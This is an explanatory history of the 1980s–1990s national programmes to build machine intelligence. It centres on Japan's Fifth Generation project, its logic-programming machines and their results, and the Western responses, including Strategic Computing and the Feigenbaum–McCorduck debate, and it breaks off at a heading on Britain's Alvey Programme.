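# The competition to build machine intelligence in the 1980s and 1990s

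## What was the competition for machine intelligence, and who took part in it?

Between about 1981 and the late 1990s, governments, armed forces, companies and universities in Japan, the United States and Western Europe spent heavily on trying to build computers that could reason, see, speak and give advice. Japan moved first. Its planners announced a "fifth generation" of computers at a conference in Tokyo in 1981, and in 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started a ten-year national project to build them. By the end of 1983 the American military had a ten-year programme called Strategic Computing, a group of American companies had set up a joint research firm, and Britain and the European Community had programmes too. Supporters of each programme argued for it partly by pointing to the others. No one built a machine with the general abilities of a person, and after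 1987 funding and confidence fell in what researchers call an AI winter.

### What the words meant

Around 1980 "machine intelligence" was a goal, and people's versions of it differed greatly in ambition. *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (Skinner, 2012) repeats a modest version, usually credited to Marvin Minsky of MIT, which defines the goal as getting computers to do things that would count as intelligent if a person did them. The most ambitious version came from DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense and the main funder of American AI since the 1960s. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the DARPA programme of that name, says the agency envisaged machines that would run ten billion instructions a second and would see, hear, speak and think like a human.

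Human-level performance, meaning performance as good as a competent person's, is much easier to reach on a single task than across most mental tasks. DENDRAL, a program that Stanford researchers began in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. For certain classes of compound it rivalled expert chemists, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's study of American government support for computing. It had no competence outside chemistry.

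DENDRAL was an early expert system: a program that gives advice in one field by applying rules collected from human specialists. Suppose, to invent a case, that a plant nursery wants a program to diagnose sick plants. A programmer interviews the nursery's best gardener and writes down what she knows:

- IF vinegar makes the soil fizz, THEN the soil is alkaline.
- IF the soil is alkaline AND the young leaves are yellow between green veins, THEN the plant is short of iron.
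- IF the plant is short of iron, THEN recommend an iron feed.

A customer reports fizzing soil and yellow leaves with green veins. The first rule applies, so the program adds "the soil is alkaline" to its facts, though the customer never mentioned it. The second rule then applies and yields "short of iron", and the third produces the advice. The part of the program that does the matching, the inference engine, contains no information about plants. The Stanford team behind MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, kept the rules separate from the engine so that anyone could replace the medical rules with rules about another subject. Software firms later sold engines without rules, known as "shells".

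If spilled weedkiller has yellowed the leaves in the same pattern, and the soil happens to be chalky, the program will still recommend iron, with no sign that anything is wrong. Researchers call this weakness brittleness, the tendency to fail badly on cases slightly outside those the builders foresaw. The National Research Council counts the name "expert system" among the technology's biggest problems because it implied a level of ability that the programs often lacked, so some users switched to "knowledge-based system".

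### The first round of promises, and the cuts

The field had been through one cycle of promise and disappointment already. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh with a talk he had written with Allen Newell, his collaborator on some of the first reasoning programs. The printed version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contained four predictions, each with a term of ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them:

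1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements" (an escape clause that makes this one hard to fail).

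The first three predictions concern single tasks, but Simon then said that in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also warned his audience that there were still very few working examples. The best was a program that found proofs in logic, and another could tell a letter O from a letter A. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late.

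The mathematician Richard Bellman immediately objected that Simon and Newell's predictions were magnificent but not scientific writing. They answered that responsible scientists had a duty to warn society of what was coming. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, a history of American AI told through its promises, Garvey (2018) credits the predictions with bringing in DARPA's money. That explanation seems too simple. According to the National Research Council, the Air Force and the Navy paid for most of Simon and Newell's work until the early 1960s, and large-scale support began only when DARPA opened a computing office in 1962. The office's first head, J. C. R. Licklider, had his own reason to fund AI, which he thought was the key to better military command systems. The funding terms were generous. MIT's Project MAC spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific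 objectives.

Those terms did not last. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research of "direct and apparent" use to a military function. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI and help it judge a growing number of grant applications. He completed the survey in two months, and the Council published it with replies by four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

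Lighthill found respectable if disappointing work in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He saw little value in the robot-building that was supposed to join the two, so he doubted that AI was a single field. He also named a general cause of failure, the combinatorial explosion. If 20 rules could apply at every step of an argument, three steps allow 8,000 possible routes and ten steps allow about ten trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can search only two or three steps deeper in the same time, so better hardware does not solve the problem. Lighthill thought it did help to give a program detailed human knowledge of one narrow subject, and his prime example of success was DENDRAL. This approach revived the field a few years later, but in Britain his report did more damage to AI than any other. An introductory note to the online edition describes a massive loss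 of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

It is less clear how deep the American cuts went. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher whom Garvey quotes, remembered DARPA cutting contracts of two million dollars a year "to almost nothing". The National Research Council reports that DARPA's funding for the three leading universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford) did not fall much, while the agency demanded more reports and tangible results. These accounts can both be right if the cuts fell unevenly, and there are signs that they did. DARPA moved funds out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. It had also committed $3 million a year for five years to a speech-recognition programme, but dropped the planned second phase after a quarrel about whether the resulting programs had met their targets.

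By the late 1970s, researchers who wanted substantial funding needed better arguments for it. Promises were no longer persuasive, partly because researchers had kept making bigger ones. Moravec recalled that people felt unable to promise less in a new proposal than they had in the last. Expert systems provided one new argument, since they did something a customer might pay for. The other, according to Garvey, was that somebody else might build intelligent machines first.

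### The participants and what they wanted

Governments wanted economic standing. MITI had guided Japan's post-war industries and now turned to computing, while ministers elsewhere feared for their own computer makers. Armed forces wanted an advantage in battle, so DARPA promised the US Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an assistant for its pilots and the Navy a battle management system. Some companies hoped to sell expert systems or the special computers that ran them, and others hoped to use the systems to keep the knowledge of skilled employees who were about to retire or lose their jobs.

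Universities wanted grants, posts and students, and this motive was stronger than official documents suggest. Roland and Shiman write that Robert Kahn, the DARPA office director who first conceived Strategic Computing, saw it as a source of patronage for "his professional family". Federal spending on AI research did rise, from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council.

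Each party borrowed the others' arguments. DARPA's planning document for Strategic Computing, quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA tried to build Skynet in the 1980s*, forecast that the electronics industry would "create a home market for applications of machine intelligence". This commercial argument made sense for a weapons agency because Congress was worried about Japanese competition. Industry received about 60 per cent of the programme's funds.

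Some people also worked on more than one side. Newell sat on the board that advised DARPA on the targets for its speech programme. His university, Carnegie Mellon, then became one of the main contractors and built the program that came closest to meeting those targets. James and Janet Baker worked on the DARPA programme as doctoral students, joined IBM in 1975 and moved to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon in 1979. They founded the speech-recognition firm Dragon Systems in 1982 and were taking DARPA contracts by 1986. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA during part of the lean 1970s, had been a research manager at the electronics company RCA.

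Some of the experts who judged the foreign threat stood to gain from the response to it. The most striking example is Edward Feigenbaum, who had studied under Simon and helped to start DENDRAL at Stanford. Japanese planners consulted him about their project, and he gave an invited address at its launch in 1981, praising its prospects. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. This was not necessarily dishonest, since few people understood the subject well enough to advise anyone.

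The main programmes were these. Sums are in the money of the time.

| Programme | Dates | Sponsor | Stated goal | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation project | 1982–1992 | MITI, through the institute ICOT | Parallel computers built around logic programming | $500 million planned (Garvey); just under ¥57 billion, about $320 million, spent by 1994 |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | DARPA | Machine intelligence with military uses | $1 billion planned (National Research Council); "an extra $1 billion" spent (Roland and Shiman) |
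| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | From the early 1980s, with no fixed end | 13 American corporations | Shared research for the member companies | Paid for by members; Garvey gives no sum |
| Alvey Programme | 1983 to the late 1980s | British government | Information technology research, including knowledge-based systems | $500 million (Garvey, who does not say whether planned or spent) |
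| ESPRIT | From 1983 | European Community | Joint information technology research across Europe | $1.5 billion over five years (Garvey, who does not say whether planned or spent) |

("Logic programming" means writing a program as facts and rules from which the computer draws conclusions.)

These figures may be unreliable. The Japanese project seems to have spent about two-thirds of the planned sum, though the yen moved so much over the decade that any comparison in dollars is rough. The British and European sums are also converted from other currencies. The planned and spent totals for Strategic Computing are the same round number, which is a little suspicious, and the National Research Council warns that budget categories for such programmes were somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. The difference between its totals for federal AI spending with and without Strategic Computing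 is about $435 million for the programme's AI research from 1984 to 1988. That is compatible with a billion dollars over ten years once chips and computer designs are added, but does not confirm it.

### In what sense it was a race

Unlike the contest for the world chess title, the national programmes had no common goal. Japanese engineers set speed targets in logical inferences per second, DARPA wanted a vehicle that could steer itself, and the sponsors of ESPRIT wanted European organisations to do research together. Meeting every Japanese target would have neither helped nor hindered DARPA's work on its vehicle. Japan's Fifth Generation project, the supposed front-runner, also did not behave much like a competitor, since, as Garvey points out, it included no plans for commercial products.

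The programmes competed for money and standing, and each party's fear of falling behind changed what the others did. Such "race dynamics" require only that people with budgets believe in the rivalry, not that the parties share a goal. Garvey writes that the Japanese project provoked MCC and Strategic Computing, and that the size of Strategic Computing then inspired ESPRIT. It seems doubtful that this is how ESPRIT started, since it began in the same year that DARPA announced Strategic Computing. But the size of the American programme may well have influenced how large ESPRIT grew.

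Roland and Shiman list several reasons for Strategic Computing besides Japan's announcement: new chips and computer designs that made the technology look ready, the Reagan administration's increase in defence spending, and the Falklands War of 1982, which had shown how vulnerable an industrial power could be to "smart" weapons. DARPA might therefore have started something similar without the announcement, though probably later and with less money.

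## What did Japan try to build, and what did it deliver?

MITI began preparing the Fifth Generation project several years before the Tokyo conference of October 1981. In the mid-1970s it asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body it supported, to study a computer that would depart from all existing designs. A research committee started work in 1979 and, with its subcommittees, held well over a hundred meetings. Koichi Furukawa, a senior researcher on the project, recounts this history in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993). He writes that by the end of the 1970s Japanese computers were about as advanced as foreign ones, so little was left to gain from catching up. MITI wanted to contribute something original to world science and accepted that the attempt was risky.

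The name "fifth generation" came from the habit of numbering computers by their components: valves in the first generation, transistors in the second, then integrated circuits, then chips holding far more circuits. The fifth generation would differ in how it worked. The committee considered several types of machine, including database computers, workstations and supercomputers for scientific calculation, and focused mainly on computers that draw inferences from stored knowledge. Supercomputing and robotics had their own national projects, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

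The committee aimed to build a prototype with a thousand processors that would together perform between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives a timetable of three years for basic technology, four for small and medium-sized subsystems, and three for the complete prototype. MITI later added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvements. The main prototypes were running in 1992, and the project formally closed in March 1993.

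MITI and the Japanese computer manufacturers jointly founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. It opened in April 1982 with Kazuhiro Fuchi as its scientific director. Most of its researchers were company engineers on loan for about four years. In 1991 ICOT had 90 members, and another 500 people worked on the project at its subcontractors.

### The technical bet

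A conventional program tells the computer what to do, step by step. In logic programming the computer works out the steps itself from facts and rules, as a very small railway timetable shows:

- Fact: a train runs from Kyoto to Nagoya.
- Fact: a train runs from Nagoya to Tokyo.
- Rule: a traveller can get from A to C with one change IF a train runs from A to some town B AND a train runs from B to C.

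Suppose someone asks whether a traveller can get from Kyoto to Tokyo with one change. In the first inference, the computer matches the question to the conclusion of the rule, with Kyoto as A and Tokyo as C. This leaves two smaller questions, whether a train runs from Kyoto to some town B and whether one runs from B to Tokyo. The second inference matches the first of these to the Kyoto–Nagoya fact, which makes B Nagoya, and the third matches the other to the Nagoya–Tokyo fact. The computer can then answer yes, although neither fact covers the whole journey from Kyoto to Tokyo.

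This program works backward from a question, as does Prolog, the language ICOT started with. The plant diagnosis program described earlier worked forward from facts to advice.

A machine running at 30,000 LIPS could answer the railway question 10,000 times a second, and one running at 100 million LIPS, the bottom of the target range, could answer it about 33 million times a second. LIPS is a rough measure, because matching two complicated structures takes longer than matching two place names, and a program also spends time on attempts that fail.

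Logic programming appealed to the planners because it seemed to serve several purposes. The two railway facts are already a small database, and the rule is already a program. Kowalski, in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, praised the Japanese for seeing that the approach could contribute to databases and software specification as well as to AI. He also thought it well suited to parallel computers, which have many processors working at the same time. If fifty trains leave Kyoto, there are fifty candidates for town B, and fifty processors can check one each without waiting for the others.

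ICOT was betting that people could write useful knowledge as logical statements, that reasoning consisted largely of drawing inferences from them, and that using many processors would make this fast enough. Under the plan, engineers would build machines to run a logic programming language fast, and everyone else would write programs in that language. If it suited either group poorly, the work of both would suffer.

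### The machines and the change of language

ICOT's researchers needed something to work on before they had a parallel computer, so they first built the Personal Sequential Inference machine, or PSI. It was a single-user workstation with one processor, designed for a version of Prolog. They aimed to match the fastest Prolog system of the time, which ran on a large DEC computer. The first PSI ran at about 35,000 LIPS, exceeding that target, and ICOT produced around a hundred of them as a common research tool. Its successor, PSI-II, reached 330,000 LIPS in a cabinet one-sixth the size.

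PSI programmers used ESP, which extended Prolog with a way to organise large programs into modules. They wrote the machine's whole operating system in it. Seif Haridi and Siwert Sundström of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science thought this clearly demonstrated the language's flexibility. Their paper, *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, also calls ESP the first language to combine logic programming with object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of units that hold their own data and respond to messages.

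Prolog was less suitable for a parallel machine. Suppose the timetable also lists a train from Kyoto to Nara, before the one to Nagoya. Prolog tries Nara as town B, finds no train from there to Tokyo, goes back and tries Nagoya. This "backtracking" is convenient because the programmer doesn't have to write instructions for the search, but ICOT's researchers thought it too complicated to run efficiently on many processors. Prolog also had no good way to describe several processes that run at once and wait for information from one another.

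They looked abroad for alternatives. Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in Britain had designed a parallel logic language, and the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro had designed Concurrent Prolog during a visit to ICOT in 1982. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT then designed a simpler language, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). Each rule in GHC begins with a condition called a guard, and the program waits until it has enough information to test the guard. Furukawa compares this to a ticket machine that has taken a passenger's money and waits for the passenger to press a button. Once a guard succeeds, the program commits to that rule and discards the alternatives.

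GHC became the core of KL1, the language of all the later machines. KL1 let programmers mark which processor should do each piece of work and with what priority. These marks affected a program's speed but not its answers, so a programmer could get the logic right first and distribute the work afterwards. JIPDEC's review calls the invention of GHC the most important achievement for the project's success.

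A program that has committed to Nara cannot go back and try Nagoya, so KL1 had lost the automatic search that was one of Prolog's main attractions. Furukawa calls this a serious drawback. ICOT's researchers devised several ways for programmers to put the search back by hand, and Fuchi found one of the best. His program took each fact and looked for questions that it fitted, instead of taking a question and looking for facts to fit it. This method requires the facts to contain no unknowns, which is true of many practical problems but not all. A programmer who needed Prolog's full two-way matching could write it in KL1, but the program would then run 10 to 100 times less efficiently.

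Haridi and Sundstrom report that the change also kept ICOT from making good use of much of its early research on natural language, because it had only partial success in translating Prolog's style of programming into KL1. Researchers outside ICOT found ways to combine Prolog with GHC, but too late for the project to adopt them.

### Targets and measured speeds

For the final stage, ICOT had five models of Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) built, with different processors and connections between them. The largest, PIM/p, had 512 processors, two others had 256 each, and the two smallest had 16 each. ICOT's figure of about 1,000 processors for its system is correct only as the total for all five machines, while the 1981 plan had described a single prototype with 1,000.

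The project met the lower end of its speed target. Furukawa expected a peak of more than 100 million LIPS from a PIM with 256 processors, and *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) gives a measured speed of 150 million. The project closed before reaching one billion LIPS. Furukawa thought a large cabinet of processors could reach that speed by about 2000.

| Machine | Processors | Speed in LIPS |
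|---|---|---|
| First PSI | 1 | 35,000 |
| PSI-II | 1 | 330,000 |
| PIM/m | 256 | More than 100 million, expected peak |
| Sun workstation running KL1, 1993 | 1 | 2 million |
| DEC machine running KL1, 1993 | 1 | 3.7 million |

Peak speed is a poor measure of useful work, as Furukawa himself warned. ICOT's best result came from a theorem prover called MGTP, which ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. A program for routing wires on a chip ran only 16 times faster on 64 processors, which made it about as fast as one high-end conventional computer doing the same task.

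The difference probably has to do with how much the processors had to communicate. A theorem prover can give each processor a separate branch of the search to work on independently for a while. In the routing program, every piece of wire was a process that sent messages to the wires it might join and waited for replies before it determined where to turn. Basic operations took 10 to 100 times as long when they crossed the network between processors. Programmers therefore had to divide the work into pieces large enough to justify the delay of sending them to another processor, but numerous enough to keep every processor busy. ICOT automated this division for one class of search problems, but Furukawa says there was no universal method for the rest.

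### Why ordinary computers caught up

The last two rows of the table come from *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (1994), in which Shunichi Uchida, a research leader at ICOT, reports on a new version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers. Dividing 100 million LIPS among 256 processors gives about 390,000 for each PIM processor. A single Sun workstation was about five times as fast, and the DEC machine more than nine times. About forty DEC machines would have equalled the parallel prototype's 150 million LIPS if they had lost no time communicating. That assumption is generous, but the comparison shows how little advantage the special processors still had.

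ICOT's special hardware had started with an advantage. Each word in a PSI's memory carried a tag recording what kind of data it held, and the hardware could check the tag while doing other work, whereas an ordinary computer needed extra instructions. But this was a one-time saving, and manufacturers of general-purpose chips, who had far more customers to pay for development, kept producing faster models. ICOT was also improving its software in ways that did not depend on special hardware. Better translation of programs into machine instructions accounted for much of the tenfold gain from the first PSI to PSI-II, and the new KL1 system of 1993 translated programs into C, a language that practically every computer could run.

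Haridi and Sundström date the general move away from dedicated hardware to 1985, only three years into the project. They think ICOT reacted too slowly, perhaps because its long-term plan was so fixed. They also think it could have done more for industry by finding small additions to standard chips that would help them run logic languages. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel was more sympathetic. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), he accepts that general-purpose machines could overtake a specialised one before it was ready, but predicts that machines dedicated to logic programming would eventually be crucial. Uchida's figures from two years later are evidence against that prediction.

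### What the machines could do

The vision that accompanied the 1981 announcement went well beyond fast inference to computers that would converse in ordinary language, translate, and interpret pictures. Bibel says the early report contained this vision for political reasons and that the public mistook it for the project's final targets. This is partly fair, since the formal targets concerned processors and inference speeds. But the planners had themselves put "intelligent assistant for human activities" into their diagram of the fifth-generation computer, so they probably expected readers to take an interest in it.

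By 1992 ICOT had a working parallel operating system, databases for irregular material such as dictionaries and biological records, and about twenty parallel applications. These included the theorem prover, the chip-wiring program, and a program that lined up protein sequences so that biologists could compare them. Another, HELIC-II, analysed criminal cases. It used one store of rules from the penal code and another of past cases to work out the judgments a court might reach.

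MGTP later solved open problems in the algebra of quasigroups, in a collaboration with researchers at the Australian National University. HELIC-II could reason about the law only after people had written the rules and cases in a formal language. Uchida wrote that the legal work needed more of these descriptions and help from legal experts, and that a "culture gap" separated those experts from computer scientists. He thought the ultimate goal of the legal work was still very far away.

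The project delivered much less of the everyday abilities it had promised. It produced an early language-understanding system called DUALS, and Furukawa includes natural language processing among the project's parallel applications. But ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* lists natural language among the fields to which the technology would be applied next, and it claims no achievement in translation or vision. Nothing in the project's record resembles a computer that an ordinary person could talk with about a subject of their choice.

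### What it cost

Published figures for the budget seem to differ by about a third, almost entirely because of exchange rates. MITI's annual spending on the project started at ¥0.4 billion in 1982, peaked at ¥7.2 billion in 1991 and fell to ¥3.6 billion in the final year, for a total of about ¥54 billion. A two-year follow-on project cost another ¥1.3 billion a year, which accounts for the higher total given earlier.

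The yen rose greatly against the dollar over the decade, so dollar totals for the project depend on the exchange rate used. JIPDEC converted each year's budget at a rate for the period, from ¥215 to the dollar in the early years to ¥140 at the end, and its annual figures add up to about $327 million. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives almost the same total in yen but converts it to $416.54 million, which implies a single rate of ¥130. The $320 million quoted earlier for the whole period to 1994 implies a rate of nearly ¥180.

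The exchange rate also affects the comparison with the original plan. Garvey's figure of $500 million would have been about ¥107 billion at ¥215 to the dollar. Assuming that rate, MITI spent about half of what people abroad expected it to spend, rather than the two-thirds the dollar figures suggest.

### Was it a failure?

Assessments agree that the project had little commercial success. A high-level committee that MITI set up to assess it rated the results highly as academic work but found them too far from the market's needs for companies to sell within a few years. Feigenbaum and Shrobe report that none of the applications got beyond the demonstration stage. The manufacturers became disenchanted because customers had no useful applications on offer and the project relied entirely on a programming language outside the mainstream. Even Bibel, who judged the project an "outstanding success",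 said its economic effect at the time was close to zero.

The project's main defence is that it had no planned products. In a 2019 article in the *Pacific Historical Review*, Garvey calls the Fifth Generation the first large national AI project free from military influence and corporate profit motives, and describes it as open, international and directed at public goods. American experts nevertheless presented it as an economic threat, and people later remembered it as a failure. Donahue writes in *The Next Generation Computer* that American visitors did not recognise what the Japanese were trying to do because they did not see their own research goals in ICOT's work.

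There is good evidence that this defence was not invented afterwards. Fuchi told the American magazine Creative Computing (1984) that he was not looking for spin-off benefits, because individual companies could pursue short-term gains without a national project. ICOT also behaved much as Garvey says. It held international conferences and ran a visitors' programme with the US National Science Foundation. The American computer scientist Evan Tick spent a year there from 1987 on the programme's first grant, as he recounts in Tick (1992), *ICOT Evaluation Report*. In August 1992 ICOT began giving away its software over the internet.

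Garvey's description still seems a little too generous. The project paid for the work of hundreds of people inside computer companies, and those companies had their own reasons for lending staff to ICOT. Japanese planners quoted in the same issue of Creative Computing hoped that the research would "provide our country with bargaining power". The openness was also limited in practice, because most of the software ran only on ICOT's own machines. Haridi and Sundström say this effectively prevented other researchers from sharing the results, and that MITI should have released the software sooner. Making the software run on other machines became the main task of the follow-on project.

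Donahue's explanation may account for much of the project's reputation in America, but not for the disappointment of Japanese manufacturers or the findings of MITI's own committee. The absence of planned products also doesn't settle whether the research was good value. Fuchi expected the basic technology to have its greatest effect on personal computers. By the end of 1994, the project's free software had reached about 2,200 sites, mainly for research and teaching, which was a respectable number for an academic programming system but a small one for a new foundation of computing.

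Most of the favourable reviewers were also close to the project. Bibel had given an invited lecture at the 1981 conference and shared Fuchi's vision of logic, and he acknowledges that readers may regard him as biased. Haridi and Sundström's institute existed partly because of ICOT's example. It is easy to accept the reviewers' findings that ICOT delivered nearly everything it had promised on time and trained a large number of young engineers. Bibel's claim that logic improved the production of software "by orders of magnitude" is harder to accept. He was impressed by how much parallel software ICOT had written in about two and a half years, but no second team had written the same programs in a conventional language for comparison.

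General-purpose parallel computers, mainly for numerical work, were already coming onto the market as the project ended, and ICOT had to adapt its software to them. There is therefore little reason to believe the magazine Tokyo Weekender's claim that the project helped inspire the parallel processing in today's smartphones and search engines.

The most useful criticism of ICOT, and the one that best fits the evidence, is that it tried to do basic research on an industrial timetable. Haridi and Sundström argue that a fixed ten-year period harms creative work, and that researchers should set each stage's goals according to what they learned in the last. They think ICOT advanced the subject for its first seven years or so, then spent most of the last four building prototypes it had already envisaged. ICOT did make its detailed plans stage by stage, but it kept its commitment to special machines.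 It largely met its stated engineering targets, though at the bottom of the range for speed, but those targets did not measure whether anyone would want to use the result.

### The successor

MITI's next large computing programme, Real World Computing, began in 1992 and ran for about ten years. It dealt with information that is hard to express as exact logical statements, such as speech and images, and it emphasised neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting numerical connections to fit examples. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the British computer scientist Philip Treleaven calls the original plan the most valuable part of the project, because it had brought experts together to agree on the future and then passed their conclusions to industry. He was struck by how closely the new programme's documents resembled that plan. The central technical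 idea must have differed, though, since logic programming was no longer the programme's unifying idea.

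## Why did other governments see a threat, and how did they respond?

*The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck, made the best-known argument that Japan's project threatened other countries. It warned Americans that the project could end their lead in everything from computing to finance. But Feigenbaum had advised the project's planners, and at the Tokyo conference in October 1981 he had praised the project and, as Garvey notes, called for more international collaboration.

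### The argument of the 1983 book

Feigenbaum and McCorduck reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Knowledge is replacing land, labour and capital as the main source of national wealth.
2. Japan has almost no natural resources, so it has to dominate the computer industry and build a "knowledge industry".
3. The Fifth Generation project is its attempt to do this, and success would make Japan the dominant industrial power.
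4. The United States therefore needs a large national project of its own, for its prosperity and its defence.

They took the idea about knowledge from Daniel Bell, a Harvard sociologist who had described a coming "postindustrial society". *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a version of the book for the magazine Creative Computing, supported it with employment figures. In 1900 nearly 40 per cent of American workers were needed to feed the country, but by the early 1980s only 3 per cent were. Labour economists expected manufacturing to shrink in the same way, from 25 per cent of the workforce to 4 or 5 per cent in less than fifty years.

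These figures show people moving into offices and services, but they don't show that the new wealth would come from machines that reason, or that the first country to build such machines would stay ahead. The argument depends on both claims, and the second looks especially weak. A country can refuse to sell its oil, but it is much harder to keep a programming method from spreading abroad. Japan's own project used logic programming from France and Britain and expert systems from the United States.

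Japan had 110 million people on less land than Montana and had to pay for imported fuel and materials. This was the basis for the claim that it had to lead in computing, but any successful export can pay for imports, and Japan was already selling cars and consumer electronics all over the world. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's own account of a visit to ICOT in August 1982 also gives some reason to doubt that the nation had staked its survival on the project. They found forty researchers sharing long tables, with a couple of Apple IIs in the corner. Some of the researchers came from firms that expected the project to be an international embarrassment and had lent staff only under pressure from MITI.

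MITI also had more ordinary motives. Unger (1987), in *The Fifth Generation Fallacy*, linked Japan's bet on AI to its writing system, whose thousands of characters made typing and data processing awkward. The computer scientist Brian Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, thought chip factories would soon produce far more chips than businesses could use, so manufacturers needed computers simple enough to sell to everyone. His explanation implies commercial competition, but of a familiar kind. He also complained that the press often confused the Fifth Generation project with MITI's separate supercomputer project, which aimed at ten billion arithmetic operations a second and really could have taken business from American manufacturers.

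John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, accepted that knowledge-based programs would become more important. His *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) objected to language suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive. He expected ICOT to succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. He was more doubtful about common-sense reasoning, his own subject, because it required discoveries that no one could schedule. When he visited ICOT, he was told that no one was working on it.

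McCarthy also argued that a foreign threat would not by itself justify a national plan. The Apollo Moon programme could follow a plan because engineers knew from the start roughly what they had to build and could drop any work that did not contribute to it. In AI, nobody knew which research would matter, so a plan might cut the most useful work. It might also favour the group with the best political skills. McCarthy preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for grants, and he welcomed MCC, the research consortium that American companies had set up.

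This seems to me the strongest reply to the book, because it applies even if Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right about Japan.

### Weizenbaum's review

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, best known for the early conversation program ELIZA, was much more hostile. His review of the book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983 opened with a quiz that invited readers to mistake one of the book's passages for a speech by Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. He compared the book's claims with the field's earlier promises. Simon and Newell had written in 1958 that machines that think, learn and create already existed. Weizenbaum observed that, by their standards, the Japanese had little left to do. He thought the chances of full success were very slim if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. He predicted that Japan would build remarkable hardware, but nothing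 radically ahead of American designs. This was a good forecast, since ordinary workstations quickly caught up with ICOT's machines.

Weizenbaum then turned to Feigenbaum and McCorduck's case for an American programme. They quoted a Pentagon official who offered to fund one if somebody could think of a good defence application. They insisted that there were other compelling reasons, but Weizenbaum found none in the next forty pages. He told students that their work in AI laboratories would most probably serve military ends, and asked whether there were "really no choices other than that 'we' win or lose".

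Weizenbaum also criticised the book's scholarship. He thought it exaggerated the importance of Feigenbaum, who had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. The book claimed that the computer pioneer John von Neumann had left a long published argument against machine intelligence, which Weizenbaum could not identify. It also summarised objections to AI without naming anyone who held them.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck answered Weizenbaum in the letters pages that December, mainly with jokes. He had been horrified by a passage about a robot that would listen tirelessly to old people's stories, and they told him it was an obvious send-up. Weizenbaum pointed out in his reply that they had not identified the von Neumann text or supplied the missing references.

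Weizenbaum's review is better on the promises of AI than on economics. His comparison with Nazi propaganda is inflammatory and adds little to his argument. He barely considers whether Japan might take part of the computer market, which could worry even a reader who agrees with him about machine understanding.

### Why a threat worked when promises had failed

According to Garvey, such a vulnerable argument was so useful because funders no longer believed AI researchers' promises after the cuts of the 1970s. Feigenbaum gave them a threat instead. Garvey considers the two roughly equivalent, because both are statements about the future that commit the speaker to a course of action.

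Feigenbaum was warning about what Japan might do, not threatening to do harm himself, and a warning commits its author to much less than a promise does. Funders can blame a researcher who promises a machine and doesn't build it, but if Japan fails to dominate the world, the person who raised the alarm can say that the warning worked.

Japan could be a threat only if machine intelligence was possible, but an official who doubted that it was might still respond. Suppose, using invented figures, that a minister sees a one in ten chance that machine intelligence will succeed within a decade. Researchers ask for £200 million and say that success would earn the country £1 billion. A one in ten chance of £1 billion is worth £100 million, so the minister refuses. Then someone says that Japan is going ahead anyway, and that if the machines work, a country without a programme will also lose an industry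 worth £3 billion. Avoiding a one in ten chance of that loss is worth another £300 million, so the programme now looks worth £400 million, although the minister is no more optimistic about the technology.

The result also depends on assuming that Japanese success would destroy the industry and that a national programme would save it. McCarthy disputed the first assumption, and nobody could test the second in advance.

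The Japanese announcement probably did more than frighten other governments. Gaines describes it as a shock that suddenly made AI research respectable in the West. Japan's success with cars and semiconductors had made its planners credible, and they had no stake in Western researchers' grants, so their choice of AI served as an endorsement. Gaines welcomed the money but asked whether the field was being oversold again, as it had been in the 1960s.

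Garvey's evidence about Feigenbaum's motives is weaker. It comes largely from a 2007 interview in which Feigenbaum recalled that his audiences were interested in Japan's rise. Garvey infers that he set out to exploit that interest. The inference is reasonable, but Feigenbaum and McCorduck also wrote that America should "join the Japanese and other nations" in an adventure, which sounds more like his speech in Tokyo than a call to battle.

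### Britain and the Alvey Programme

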